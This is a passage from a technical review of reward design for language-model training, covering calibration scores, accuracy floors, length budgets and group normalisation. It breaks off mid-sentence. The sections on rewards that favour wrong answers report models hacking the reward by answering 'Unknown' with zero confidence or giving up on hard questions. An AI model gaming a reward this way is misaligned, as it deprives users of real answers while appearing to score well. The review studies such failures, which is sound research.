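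Most of this drop in accuracy came from a formatting habit the model picked up from training on mathematics. Damani and colleagues at first suspected that the warm-up had made the model forget things, but when they read its responses, they found that it often worked out the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding an instruction not to enter arbitrary numbers when the question has nothing to do with mathematics raised accuracy to 49.8 per cent.

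They also repeated the HotpotQA experiment with two other models. OLMo-2-7B's accuracy was 61.3 per cent with the Brier score and 61.7 without it, and Qwen3-8B's was 61.8 with it and 62.7 without. In all four comparisons, including the mathematics run, accuracy was higher by less than a point when the reward was for correctness alone. The Brier score may slightly reduce accuracy, or the differences may be due to chance.

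### Rewards that favour wrong answers

Without a reward for correctness, the models stopped answering the questions. Damani and colleagues continued training their correctness-trained model on the Brier score alone. It ended up giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy fell to zero. Tan and colleagues found the same with a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 (3B). After training on either the Brier score or the logarithmic score alone, its accuracy was at most 0.03% at every level of difficulty in four datasets.

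Tan and colleagues also ran the best-controlled test of different weights. For a given model and dataset, they used the same training settings for every reward, and even the model trained on correctness alone had to state a confidence during training. Each Qwen 2.5 run lasted 500 steps, with 64 questions per step and eight attempts at each question. The table gives Qwen 2.5's accuracy in per cent.

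| Questions | Correctness alone | Brier, weight 1 | Brier, weight 2 | Logarithmic, weight 1 | Logarithmic, weight 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, easy | 95.4 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 93.9 | 95.0 |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3 | 31.2 | 31.9 | 27.5 | 31.4 |
| DeepMath, easy | 53.1 | 51.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.3 |
| DeepMath, hard | 41.9 | 39.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.6 |
| Modified HotpotQA, easy | 62.7 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 20.2 | 62.7 |
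| Modified HotpotQA, medium | 42.5 | 41.8 | 23.2 | 6.2 | 42.0 |
| Modified HotpotQA, hard | 21.0 | 20.3 | 9.6 | 2.0 | 20.9 |
| HotpotQA | 65.7 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 64.7 | 65.4 |

In the modified HotpotQA, easy questions keep both relevant paragraphs, medium ones keep one and hard ones keep neither. With a Brier weight of 2, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. This pattern would be expected if the model avoided answering questions it was unlikely to get right, and under this reward it wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

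The logarithmic score failed at a weight of 1 but not at 0.19. Both versions used the same restricted confidence scale, so only the weight differed.

A safe optimum doesn't guarantee good training, though. Tan and colleagues also tested a reward that gives c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, which passes all their theoretical tests. On DeepMath, it produced an accuracy of 33.1 per cent on easy questions and 29.2 on hard ones, far below the accuracy from rewarding correctness alone. They describe accuracy under the safe rewards as largely similar to that from rewarding correctness alone, which is true of most of their results but not this one. A possible reason is that the penalty for a wrong answer at full confidence is about 4.3 with this reward, compared with 1 for the Brier score, and a model that begins training overconfident would receive many such penalties.

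The heavy penalty had the intended effect on confidence. Tan and colleagues arranged their safe rewards by whether they penalize overstatement or understatement more, and found that models trained with rewards more tolerant of overstatement were generally more overconfident. A designer can therefore choose whether a model is more likely to err toward overconfidence or underconfidence.

### Why some datasets escaped

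The BigMath results are puzzling at first because the model's accuracy hardly changed, even though it was right on only a third of the hard questions. That is well below the 50 per cent above which trying gives a higher reward than giving up for a Brier weight of 2. On the easy DeepMath questions, the model gave up completely, although it could get 53 per cent right.

A rough calculation fits this pattern. If a model can't tell beforehand which questions it will get right, the best it can do is state its average accuracy every time. Trying is then better than giving up only if that average is above the same 50 per cent limit. For the logarithmic score at a weight of 1, the limit is about 65 per cent.

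The correctness-only model's average accuracy, weighting the three difficulty levels equally, was 68 per cent on BigMath, 66 on ordinary HotpotQA, 45 on DeepMath and 42 on modified HotpotQA. Both unsafe rewards did severe damage on DeepMath and modified HotpotQA, where accuracy was below the limits, and little on the other two, where it was above them. Giving up on every BigMath question would have lowered the reward, so to gain from giving up, the model would have had to learn to do so only on the hard questions. Giving up selectively is easier in modified HotpotQA because the model can detect that a paragraph is missing, which may be why it kept answering many of the easy questions there.

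This explanation was made after the fact from four datasets, and Tan and colleagues leave the question of when hacking occurs to future work. It also gives designers only limited assurance that a model with high average accuracy won't hack the reward. Giving up on hard BigMath questions would still have raised the reward, and the model might have learned to do so with longer training.

Reward hacking also depends on whether the model discovers the exploit. Damani and colleagues built a toy task in which the model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicts the next one. The prompt says the model may answer −1, which is never right, with a confidence of 0. When trained with the logarithmic score, the model gave this answer nearly every time and its accuracy was zero. When trained with the Brier score at a weight of 1, it kept guessing and was right 34.4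 per cent of the time.

On HotpotQA, where the prompt suggested no such escape, Damani and colleagues' model trained with the logarithmic score still reached 59.5 per cent. Tan and colleagues' model, trained with the same score and weight, reached 20.2 per cent on similar questions that included both relevant paragraphs. The two groups used different model sizes, training settings and rules for marking an answer correct, so it is hard to tell which of these explains the gap. Damani and colleagues suspect that both the data and the model's size matter.

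### A conflict between gradients

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that the problem comes from adding the two objectives together. Their main theoretical result concerns a single training step. Let R(y) be 1 if response y is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let φ(y) be the confidence attached to it. The averages of R(y) and φ(y) over the model's responses to a question are its accuracy A and its mean confidence C. A calibration loss ℓ(C, A) increases as C rises further above A.

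The proposition makes two assumptions: the model is overconfident, so C is greater than A, and right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. It concludes that the change in parameters that raises accuracy fastest and the change that improves calibration fastest point in conflicting directions, more than 90 degrees apart. (The angle takes into account how strongly each parameter affects the response probabilities.) In the proof, the inner product of the two directions comes out as

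−(∂ℓ/∂C) × Cov(R, φ)

The derivative is positive because the model is overconfident, and the covariance is positive by assumption, so the product is negative. One way to lower an overconfident model's average confidence is to make its most confident responses rarer, and these responses are more often right.

But the proof differentiates the loss only with respect to confidence and treats accuracy as a fixed target, although accuracy also changes. Suppose a model gives a right response with confidence 0.9 half the time and a wrong one with confidence 0.7 otherwise. Its mean confidence is 0.8 and its accuracy is 0.5, a gap of 0.3. If it shifts one percentage point of probability to the wrong response, its mean confidence falls to 0.798. This would improve calibration if accuracy stayed at 0.5, but accuracy falls to 0.49, so the gap grows to 0.308.

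The same is true in general if the loss is the squared gap between C and A. Keeping the term that the proof leaves out, the inner product becomes

2 (C − A) × Var(R) × (1 − d)

where d is the average confidence of right responses minus that of wrong ones. Since d cannot exceed 1, this is never negative for an overconfident model. The conflict therefore comes from holding the target fixed. (Both formulas also assume that training can adjust the probability of each response separately, which a neural network with shared parameters can do only approximately.)

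Even with a fixed target, some changes improve both objectives when their directions are more than 90 degrees apart, unless the directions are exactly opposite. The model in the example could keep its answers and write a lower confidence number after each.

### Separate rewards for separate tokens

Ma and colleagues address this problem by preventing the confidence reward from training the answer. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The correctness reward applies only to the tokens before the marker, and the confidence reward applies only to those after it.

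During training, the model gives eight responses to each question. The target confidence for each response is the average of the share of the eight that are right and that response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If five are right, the target is 0.81 for a right response and 0.31 for a wrong one. Ma and colleagues include the group's share because a single result is a noisy estimate of the model's chance of being right.

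The confidence reward is minus the absolute distance between the stated confidence and this target. Tan and colleagues point out that this is not a proper scoring rule. In the example, a model that could not distinguish its right responses from its wrong ones would earn the most reward by stating 0.81 every time, although only 62.5 per cent are right. Ma and colleagues' proof that separate training leads to accurate confidence assumes a proper scoring rule, so it does not cover the reward they used.

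The method still worked well in practice. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on five problem sets, most of them from competitions. The table gives averages over the five.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone, confidence from token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| Correctness alone, confidence stated when tested | 57.4% | 0.372 |
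| Correctness minus Brier score | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| Separate rewards | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| Same method without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

Separate rewards gave 4.3 points higher accuracy than Damani and colleagues' summed reward, but the two methods also differ in their scoring rule and confidence target. In the closer control in the last row, separation improved accuracy by 3.5 points.

The summed reward also did worse in Ma and colleagues' other tests. Average accuracy over three programming benchmarks was 48.2 per cent with the summed reward, 51.4 with correctness alone and 51.5 with separate rewards. On the mathematics problems, the summed reward lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B and about 4.5 for Qwen3-14B, while separate rewards matched correctness alone for both models.

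Damani and colleagues' experiments give less reason to separate the rewards. When they applied the Brier score only to the analysis and confidence tokens of their correctness-trained model, accuracy was 62.0 per cent, practically the same as with the summed reward, but the calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for the summed reward. They added the confidence training after the correctness training, whereas Ma and colleagues trained both parts together, which may explain some of the difference. Damani and colleagues also trained a second model to judge the first one's answers. This can't affect accuracy, and it gave a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA, but it requires running two models.

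### Why the results differ

Damani and colleagues' theorem and Ma and colleagues' proposition could both hold for the same reward. The theorem describes the best policy under Damani and colleagues' reward, but doesn't establish whether or how quickly training reaches that policy. The proposition concerns only the direction of one step by an overconfident model.

The proposition is nevertheless a doubtful explanation for the lower accuracy. It compares a model's average confidence with its average accuracy, whereas the Brier score compares each response's confidence with that response's own result. A right response with confidence a gets a better Brier score than a wrong one with confidence b whenever a + b is greater than 1. This is usually true for an overconfident model, so the Brier score tends to reward right answers as well.

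Part of the gap comes from how the researchers measured confidence. The model rewarded for correctness alone scored 60.4 per cent when it only had to answer and the researchers computed its confidence from the probabilities of the words it wrote. Asking it to state a confidence reduced its accuracy to 57.4 per cent. Compared with that figure, the summed reward lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, the same drop as in Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA test of Qwen3-8B. The summed reward did better on three of the five problem sets and worse on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which have only 30 problems each.

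This probably understates how much the summed reward hurt performance, because the correctness-only model, unlike the summed-reward model, had never practised stating a confidence. The model trained with separate rewards also stated its confidence and reached 60.8 per cent, so the summed reward seems to have held back learning in these runs.

One possible cause is a division step in the training algorithm. The algorithm compares each response's reward with the average for its group of eight, and the standard version then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Ma and colleagues describe their algorithm with this division, while the other two teams removed it.

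If all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong, four with a confidence of 0.2 and four with 0.3, the Brier score gives them −0.04 and −0.09, which barely differ. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation turns these into +1 and −1, the same values that right and wrong responses would get under correctness alone in a group that was half right. With a summed reward, the update strengthens the whole of each response with a confidence of 0.2, including the reasoning that led to the wrong answer. Groups with no right answers are most common on hard problems, and it was on the AIME problems that the summed reward lost accuracy. Separate rewards would keep these small differences in confidence from affecting how the reasoning is trained. None of these studies isolates the effect, so it is only a possible explanation for the lost accuracy.

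The comparisons also differ in how much they changed at once.

| Comparison | What differed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, Brier weight 2 against correctness alone | Reward only | From almost none to a total collapse |
| Damani and colleagues, summed reward against correctness alone | Reward, prompt and response format | Loss of 0.2 to 0.9 points |
| Ma and colleagues, separate against summed reward | Separation, scoring rule and confidence target | Gain of 4.3 points |
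| Ma and colleagues, with and without separation | Separation | Gain of 3.5 points |

### Repeats, and an experiment still to do

The other two groups in effect repeated Damani and colleagues' experiment, with different results. Tan and colleagues used the same reward when they gave the Brier score a weight of 1. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, accuracy stayed within about a point on three datasets and fell by 1 to 2 points on DeepMath. Ma and colleagues found the larger losses described above.

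*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) tested the summed reward further by training Qwen3-8B on three tasks. The paper comes from Damani's own group, so it is not an independent replication. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, the summed reward raised accuracy from 50 to 55 per cent in medical diagnosis, but lowered it from 19 to 17 per cent on a modified HotpotQA and from 29 to 27 per cent in programming. The calibration error fell from 0.34 to 0.02 in diagnosis but only from 0.56 to 0.53 in programming, so the Brier score doesn't reliably produce good calibration either.

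Puri and colleagues also trained models to give three answers to each question, with a confidence for each. On HotpotQA, the three confidences tended to add up to 1, although the right answer was among the three less than 30 per cent of the time. Calibrated confidences would have had a lower total and received a higher reward, but the model had a strong tendency to make probabilities sum to 1, and training did not remove it. The problem was therefore in the learning rather than in the reward.

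None of these four studies trains calibration under an explicit constraint, such as a floor on accuracy or a limit on calibration error, with a multiplier that adjusts during training. Tan and colleagues' DeepMath run would be a natural test of an accuracy floor, because a fixed Brier weight of 2 made the model's accuracy collapse. The multiplier would have to respond early, because once the model answers "Unknown" in all eight attempts, every attempt gets the same reward for correctness and there is no right answer to reinforce, however large the multiplier grows.

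## Experiments that hold a language model's task score as a constraint

Researchers have trained language models under explicit thresholds, but mostly to limit the length, cost or harmfulness of responses, not to improve forecasts. These experiments are still the closest controlled comparison of constraints with weighted sums at this scale. Length also resembles a confidence score because a model can improve either one by giving up on the task. For length, it can do this by immediately giving a short, wrong answer. Each comparison depends on how carefully the researchers tuned the weighted sum, since a badly chosen weight makes any constraint look good.

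### An accuracy floor set by a frozen model

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought*, shortened the reasoning that models write before they answer. They put the threshold on the task:

minimise expected length

subject to accuracy ≥ (accuracy of the frozen original model) − ε

where ε is a small tolerance. With the Brier score in place of length, this would be the accuracy floor that nobody has yet tried in calibration training.

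The floor is relative because a suitable absolute one is hard to know before training. With an absolute floor that is too high, the model can hardly shorten its reasoning, and with one that is too low, it may drop its reasoning altogether and guess. A relative floor is also less sensitive to noise, because both models answer the same problems and an unusually hard batch lowers both scores.

Their algorithm, Constraint-Rectified Training (CRT), uses the switching method rather than a multiplier because they had seen badly tuned multipliers oscillate or make training too cautious. At each step, the trained model and the frozen one answer a batch of 128 problems. If the trained model's accuracy is below the floor by more than a small margin, the update only tries to improve accuracy. Otherwise, it only tries to reduce length. CRT compares each response's length with those of the model's current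 responses to the same problem, so the pressure to shorten continues as responses get shorter.

Once the length stops falling, CRT swaps the objective and the constraint. This second stage maximises accuracy while keeping responses about as short as they were at the end of the first. It makes up for a weakness of a frozen accuracy floor, which lets a model that has become more accurate give up that gain for shorter responses. However, the second stage has no accuracy floor.

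Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on about 15,000 problems from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and MATH. The table gives averages over the test problems from both datasets. Length is measured in tokens, the word pieces that a model reads and writes.

| Training | Accuracy | Mean length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 3,428 |
| ThinkPrune, limit of 1,000 tokens | 83.6% | 2,667 |
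| ACPO | 84.1% | 2,713 |
| O1-Pruner, penalty weight 4 | 85.0% | 3,006 |
| Accuracy floor with a multiplier | 82.3% | 2,461 |
| CRT, first stage only | 84.5% | 2,550 |
| CRT, both stages | 85.4% | 2,499 |

The two-stage method shortened responses by 27 per cent with no loss of accuracy. The multiplier method and the first stage of CRT address the same constrained problem, and switching was 2.2 points more accurate at a similar length. But Wu and colleagues report only one multiplier configuration, though they note that such methods need careful tuning.

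They also measured how often accuracy fell on problems whose responses got shorter. On SAT Math, it fell on 12.5 per cent of these problems with CRT, 37.5 per cent with ThinkPrune and 27.3 per cent with ACPO. ThinkPrune and ACPO use hand-made rules to build a preference for brevity into the reward. The percentages match counts of 2 in 16, 9 in 24 and 6 in 22, so chance could explain the differences. CRT's average response on this test also grew from 1,373 tokens to 1,582. GSM8K provides better evidence because it has about 1,300 test problems. On that test, accuracy fell on 20.0 per cent of the problems with shorter responses for CRT, 34.0 per cent for ThinkPrune and 28.7 per cent for ACPO.

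A second model, Qwen3-4B, did lose accuracy, which fell from 65.8 to 63.0 per cent across six test sets while its responses became 45 per cent shorter. It lost 2.0 points on GSM8K and 2.7 on MATH, the two datasets it had trained on, so a floor enforced on training problems did not fully preserve accuracy on new ones.

O1-Pruner, which uses a fixed penalty weight, did almost as well on Qwen3-4B, with an accuracy of 62.7 per cent and a mean length of 1,394 tokens against CRT's 1,361. Wu and colleagues tried two penalty weights for it on the DeepSeek model and report one on Qwen3-4B. With a better-chosen weight, it might have matched CRT. They also rank the methods by the relative saving in length minus five or ten times the relative loss of accuracy. This score is a weighted sum, so a designer who accepted it as the measure of success could train on it directly.

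### A budget for length

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, maximised correctness subject to a limit on average response length. The designer sets the limit at B tokens, and an adaptive multiplier λ enforces it.

The textbook version of this method subtracts λ(L − B)/B from the reward of every response, where L is the response's length and B is the token budget, so a response already below the budget gains reward by getting shorter. When this penalty was tried on a small mathematics model with a budget of 550 tokens, responses shrank to fewer than 10 tokens and training accuracy fell from 40 to 8 per cent before recovering. LACONIC therefore penalizes only tokens above the budget.

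It also caps λ so that a long correct response always earns more than a short wrong one. With a budget of 1,500 tokens and a maximum length of 4,000, that requires λ below 0.6. The cap is only a partial safeguard, because the length penalty applies whether or not the response is correct. At λ = 0.3, the penalty for a 4,000-token attempt is 0.5, so an attempt with less than a 50 per cent chance of success earns less on average than an immediate wrong answer. Confidence training has the same kind of break-even point. The adaptive multiplier reduces the problem, since λ falls once responses are short enough.

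Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B on about 40,000 mathematics problems. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, it scored 50.3 per cent over four test sets, using 2,462 tokens on average. Training on correctness alone gave 48.4 per cent with 3,484 tokens. The untrained model had scored 51.1 per cent, so the constraint did not make the model better at mathematics. All training runs cut responses off at 4,000 tokens, while the untrained model used 8,140 on average on AIME 2024 competition problems, so the cut-off probably hurt the correctness-only baseline. On a larger model, Qwen3-8B, with a budget of 1,000 tokens, responses were 46 per cent shorter and accuracy was 2.8 points lower than with training on correctness alone.

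The most useful control used a fixed multiplier instead of the adaptive one, with the other settings unchanged and a budget of 1,000 tokens.

| Multiplier | Accuracy | Mean length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (correctness alone) | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| 0.001 | 46.8% | 3,396 |
| 0.01 | 45.6% | 2,897 |
| 0.05 | 41.5% | 1,528 |
| Adaptive | 47.1% | 1,643 |

At a similar length, the adaptive multiplier gave 5.5 points more accuracy than a fixed multiplier of 0.05. The comparison covers only three fixed values, but a finer search would probably not find one that matches the adaptive multiplier, because 0.01 was already less accurate while using far more tokens. The adaptive multiplier probably does better partly because it can return to zero once the model is within budget, so that training can then concentrate on correctness. A fixed weight with a looser budget, or a weight that declines on a schedule, might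 give some of the same benefit, but the table includes neither.

The adaptive method was also easy to tune. With a budget of 1,500, a tenfold change in the multiplier's step size altered accuracy by less than a point. Tightening the budget from 2,000 to 1,000 lowered accuracy gradually, from 50.3 to 47.1 per cent. The average length on the test sets exceeded the budget in each case because the threshold applied to the training problems.

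### Several thresholds at once

Choosing weights gets harder with more side objectives. Chen, Pham and colleagues trained a query-writing model to maximise the share of queries that return the right result, subject to five conditions that each had to be met at least 95 per cent of the time: the format is correct, the query runs, the response is longer than a set minimum, the answer takes up 25 to 75 per cent of the response, and the query takes up at least a quarter of the answer. They trained on 5,000 complex examples from a synthetic dataset and compared the result with SQL-R1, which uses a hand-designed combination of rewards. The table gives the percentage of correct results on three tests.

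| Model and test | SQL-R1, as published | SQL-R1, rerun by Chen, Pham and colleagues | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Spider development | 78.1 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| 3B, Spider test | 78.9 | 79.7 | 81.3 |
| 3B, BIRD | 54.6 | 51.3 | 55.0 |
| 7B, Spider development | 84.5 | 83.3 | 85.2 |
| 7B, Spider test | 86.1 | 83.2 | 86.7 |
| 7B, BIRD | 63.1 | 60.9 | 61.9 |

The constrained model beat the rerun baseline every time, by 1.0 to 3.7 points. But the baseline's published and rerun scores differ by up to 3.3 points, and on BIRD its published 7B score is higher than the constrained model's. SQL-R1 also uses different reward components. The experiment therefore shows that simple thresholds can replace a carefully designed reward without loss, but it doesn't show how the same six signals would have performed with well-chosen fixed weights.

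In *CAPO*, Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026) searched for a better system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, without changing the model's parameters. The model acted as a customer-service agent for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The search maximised completed tasks subject to limits on requests for a human agent, excess tool calls and prompt length. A language model rewrote the prompts, and a multiplier for each limit determined which violations the rewriter should focus on.

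CAPO met every limit in all six combinations of two GPT-5 versions and three domains. Two search methods that score prompts by an equal-weight sum each did so in one case. A method that ranks prompts by Pareto dominance never did, since a prompt can be on the Pareto front and still violate a limit. A variant of CAPO with the same multipliers but a different way of choosing which prompts to rewrite met every limit in only three cases, so the multipliers don't fully explain CAPO's results.

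Nobody tuned the equal weights, and some failures were by small margins. In the shop domain with GPT-5.1, the Pareto method completed 75 per cent of tasks, compared with 62.5 per cent for CAPO. It failed because its excess tool use was 53.8 per cent against a limit of 50, and its prompt had 5,520 characters against a limit of 5,000. A designer might well prefer that prompt. The samples are also small. The airline scores are all multiples of 5 points, which suggests 20 tasks.

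Dong and colleagues also trained agents directly with fixed penalties on tool use and requests for a human, using two sets of weights. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, agents trained with the lower penalties met all the limits only in the airline domain, and those trained with the higher penalties did so only in the shop domain. In the telecom domain, agents trained with either set completed no tasks and still made too many tool calls. With the 32-billion-parameter model, agents trained with either set met every limit but performed worse on their tasks.

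| Qwen3-32B | Airline | Shop | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, limits not met | 15.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Trained with lower fixed penalties | 15.0% | 30.0% | 17.5% |
| Trained with higher fixed penalties | 0.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Prompt from a trained rewriter with adaptive multipliers | 25.0% | 37.5% | 30.0% |

With the higher penalties, agents stayed well within the limits but completed almost no tasks, a risk known from theory. But Dong and colleagues tried only two sets of weights, and even the lower set may have been too high for the larger model. The method in the last row also changes the prompt instead of the model's parameters. A fairer test would train the agent directly with adaptive multipliers, but they do not report one.

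### Earlier work on over-optimised reward models

An older experiment tested fixed weights more fairly. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied reward models, which are learned scores that stand in for human judgement during training. Raising such a score past a certain point makes responses worse. The team trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using one score for resemblance to a reference reply and another for matching its intent. In place of human ratings, they used an average of other automatic measures of text quality.

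They found the pair of scores at which quality peaked and used them as thresholds. The best version kept the model as close as possible to the original GPT-2 while requiring each score to *equal* its threshold. Its multipliers could become negative, so they could push a score back down if it rose above its threshold.

Moskovitz and colleagues used 10 initial runs to choose the fixed weights and the same number to find the thresholds. Over five runs per method, two constrained versions achieved higher quality than the weighted sum, and the best one also maintained its quality better when training lasted three times as long. Setting the thresholds 10 per cent too high or too low reduced quality, so in this case a threshold needed as much tuning as a weight.

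The two successful versions also had a different main objective from the baseline, which maximised the scores themselves. A third version, which kept the weighted sum as its objective and capped each score, did less well. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, but part of the two successful versions' advantage may have come from the new objective rather than the constraints.

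*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later used the method as a baseline, but replaced the smooth function that bounded the multipliers with clipping because the multipliers had stayed high for too long after the constraints were met. In safety training, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a similar constrained method, Safe RLHF, which maximises a learned helpfulness score subject to a limit on expected harmfulness. One successor to Safe RLHF requires the limit to hold with high confidence, and another constrains the whole distribution of harm. Li and colleagues use fixed weights for objectives that the designer is willing to trade off and multipliers for those with hard limits.

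*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed weight but applies it only to violations. It objects that multiplier methods guarantee safety only for an average of policies. In the notation used here, it would maximise

V(r₀) − λ max(0, θ − V(r₁))

The made-up courier robot shows how this penalty differs from a weighted sum. With a predictability threshold of 7 and λ = 3, keeping to the lane scores 4, creeping along the wall scores 2, and tossing a coin between them scores 4.5. The coin toss is now the only optimum and stays so for any λ above 2.5, so the designer only needs a large enough weight. But the penalty depends on the expected shortfall, which training has to estimate from many responses at once.

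### How group normalisation changes the weights

A nominal weight may also differ from the weight that training actually applies. Many of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which divides by the standard deviation of a group of responses, the step that may have cost accuracy in confidence training. With a weighted sum, each response's score is

(r₀ + w r₁ − group mean) / (standard deviation of r₀ + w r₁)

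If the responses in a group are all right or all wrong, they share the same r₀, which drops out of the numerator. The numerator and denominator are then both proportional to w, so w cancels, and a weight of 0.001 has the same effect on these questions as a weight of 1.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) measured the effect with a simulated agent that received separate penalties for entering lava and for battery use. It tested nine weights for the lava penalty, from 0 to 1. When the method summed the penalties into one reward, even the smallest positive weight, 0.01, reduced visits to the lava almost to the minimum. When it normalised each reward separately before combining them with the same weights, visits fell gradually as the lava weight rose.

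LACONIC also normalises the combined reward. This may explain why a fixed multiplier of 0.001 lowered accuracy by 1.6 points while hardly shortening responses, although a difference that small could be noise. An adaptive multiplier can partly correct the distortion because it responds to the measured length. But in groups whose responses are all correct or all incorrect, lowering λ has no effect until it reaches zero.

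Summing rewards can also magnify trivial differences. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that when one reward rises as the other falls, their sum barely varies, so dividing by its standard deviation inflates noise. For example, if a right but long response has a total reward of 1 and a wrong but short one has 0.98, GRPO gives this group of two the same advantages as if the rewards were 1 and 0.

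Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) proposed the separate normalisation in *GDPO* and tested it on mathematics with a reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. With equal weights, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4 per cent on AIME 2024 with separate normalisation, compared with 23.1 per cent when they normalised the sum, and it exceeded the length limit less often. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 53.1 and 50.2 per cent. Removing the division by the standard deviation was not a reliable alternative. In a tool-calling task, the model trained that way used the correct format in 0 per cent of responses, compared with 76 per cent for ordinary GRPO and 81 per cent for separate normalisation.

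Other papers partly support the diagnosis. *LightningRL* (2026) reports that separate normalisation greatly reduces the share of response pairs that receive nearly the same training signal. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that normalising a sum makes responses with equal totals indistinguishable, and counts this as a loss of information. But a designer who intends the weights as exchange rates wants responses with equal totals to count as equally good.

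Separate normalisation doesn't preserve those exchange rates, because it multiplies the nominal weight on the side objective by the ratio of the two standard deviations, σ₀/σ₁, which varies from question to question. If 8 of 16 responses are right and 15 are short enough, a weight of 1 has the effect of a weight of 2.1. If 1 is right and 8 are short enough, it has the effect of a weight of 0.5. The method gives smoother control, but the policy it favours may therefore not be the one that maximises the original weighted sum.

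Normalisation also does not make every weight effective. Liu, Dong and colleagues reduced the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5 in the 7-billion-parameter model. On AIME, the share of responses over the length limit changed by at most 1.3 points with either kind of normalisation, and it rose clearly only at 0.25. They attribute this to length being much easier to learn than correctness. Another possible reason is that the optimal policy under a weighted sum changes only in jumps as the weights vary. *CARL* (2026) reports a more harmful jump after adding a reward for attending to the constraints stated in a planning problem. Weights from 0.001 to 0.005 improved Qwen3-8B's performance, but at 0.01 it fell far below the baseline. The relative influence of the objectives can also shift during training. In a tool-use experiment with equal weights, *SAW* (2026) shows that the correctness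 reward levelled off early while the format reward kept changing.

Liu, Dong and colleagues got better results when they gave the length reward only for correct answers. With separate normalisation, this change raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, above the 55.4 per cent it had scored before training. The share of responses over the limit rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent, still far below the original 85.6 per cent. A wrong answer now earns no reward however short it is, so the model cannot gain by failing deliberately. It can still gain by giving a shorter answer that is more likely to be wrong: at equal weights, a short attempt with a 30 per cent chance of success earns 0.6 on average, while a long one with a 55 per cent chance earns 0.55.

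This remedy does not work for confidence. If a model received its confidence reward only when its answer was right, its best strategy would be to always state complete confidence, because overconfidence in a wrong answer would not reduce its reward.

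## Evidence from recorded data and live services

A language model can give millions of wrong answers during training without hurting anyone, but a hospital cannot let a program try bad treatments to see what happens, and a company can test only a few versions of its service on customers. Researchers in these settings mostly work from records of past decisions by other people or programs. They must estimate both returns from those records, so a policy can appear to meet a threshold when it does not.

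Only some of this work involves a prediction objective. The recommendation services instead balance viewing or listening time against other goals, but their comparisons of weights and constraints involve real users.

### Estimating a return from old decisions

One common technique reweights the records. If doctors gave a treatment in 10 per cent of cases and a new policy would give it in 50 per cent, each recorded use counts five times. Over a sequence of decisions these weights multiply, and few records remain useful. If doctors had chosen between two treatments by tossing a coin every hour, a policy that always gives the first treatment would match only 1 in 1,024 records over ten hours, or about ten patients out of 10,000.

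Le, Voloshin and Yue point out in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) that checking a constraint from records is the same estimation problem. Their bound on how far a policy can miss its threshold includes the error in the estimated return. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound multiplies the error of each fitting step by about 1,000, and by more if the new policy often reaches situations that are rare in the records.

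Searching for a good policy makes the problem worse, because it favours policies whose returns the records happen to overstate. Suppose the courier robot needs a predictability of 7, and its designer has 20 candidate policies that all have a true predictability of 6.5. If the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, each policy has a 31 per cent chance of appearing to pass, and at least one almost certainly will. Testing the policies that pass on records kept out of the search would expose most of these false passes.

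Le and colleagues tested their method on a simulated racing car, where they could check their estimates by driving. They learned from about 5,000 recorded runs and required the car to brake less and keep closer to the middle of the lane than an ordinary trained agent did. The resulting mixture of policies met both constraints and drove about as well as that agent. When they used the multipliers from this method as fixed weights in another learning algorithm, the car still did well on the main objective but violated the constraints. One would expect this result from the scalarization fallacy, though the change of algorithm may also have contributed.

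### Fitting a patient model for prediction and treatment

Futoma and colleagues faced the same estimation problem with their model of intensive-care patients. The model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). At any time the patient is in one of a few hidden states, which determine the likely measurements, and treatments change the chances of moving between states. Their method, POPCORN, chooses the model's parameters to maximise

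log-likelihood of the records + λ × estimated value of the policy

With λ = 0 this is the usual two-stage approach, which fits the model first and plans afterwards. When λ is very large, prediction hardly matters.

In the tiger problem, a two-state model fitted for prediction describes the irrelevant number instead of the clue to the safe door. The clue has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the irrelevant number has one of 0.1. Each is centred on either 0 or 1 for a whole trial. If the model's two states track the centre of one number, the model can predict that number to within its noise, but it has to cover both possible centres of the other number with one wide bell curve. For a number with noise σ, tracking the centre raises the log-likelihood of each observation by about

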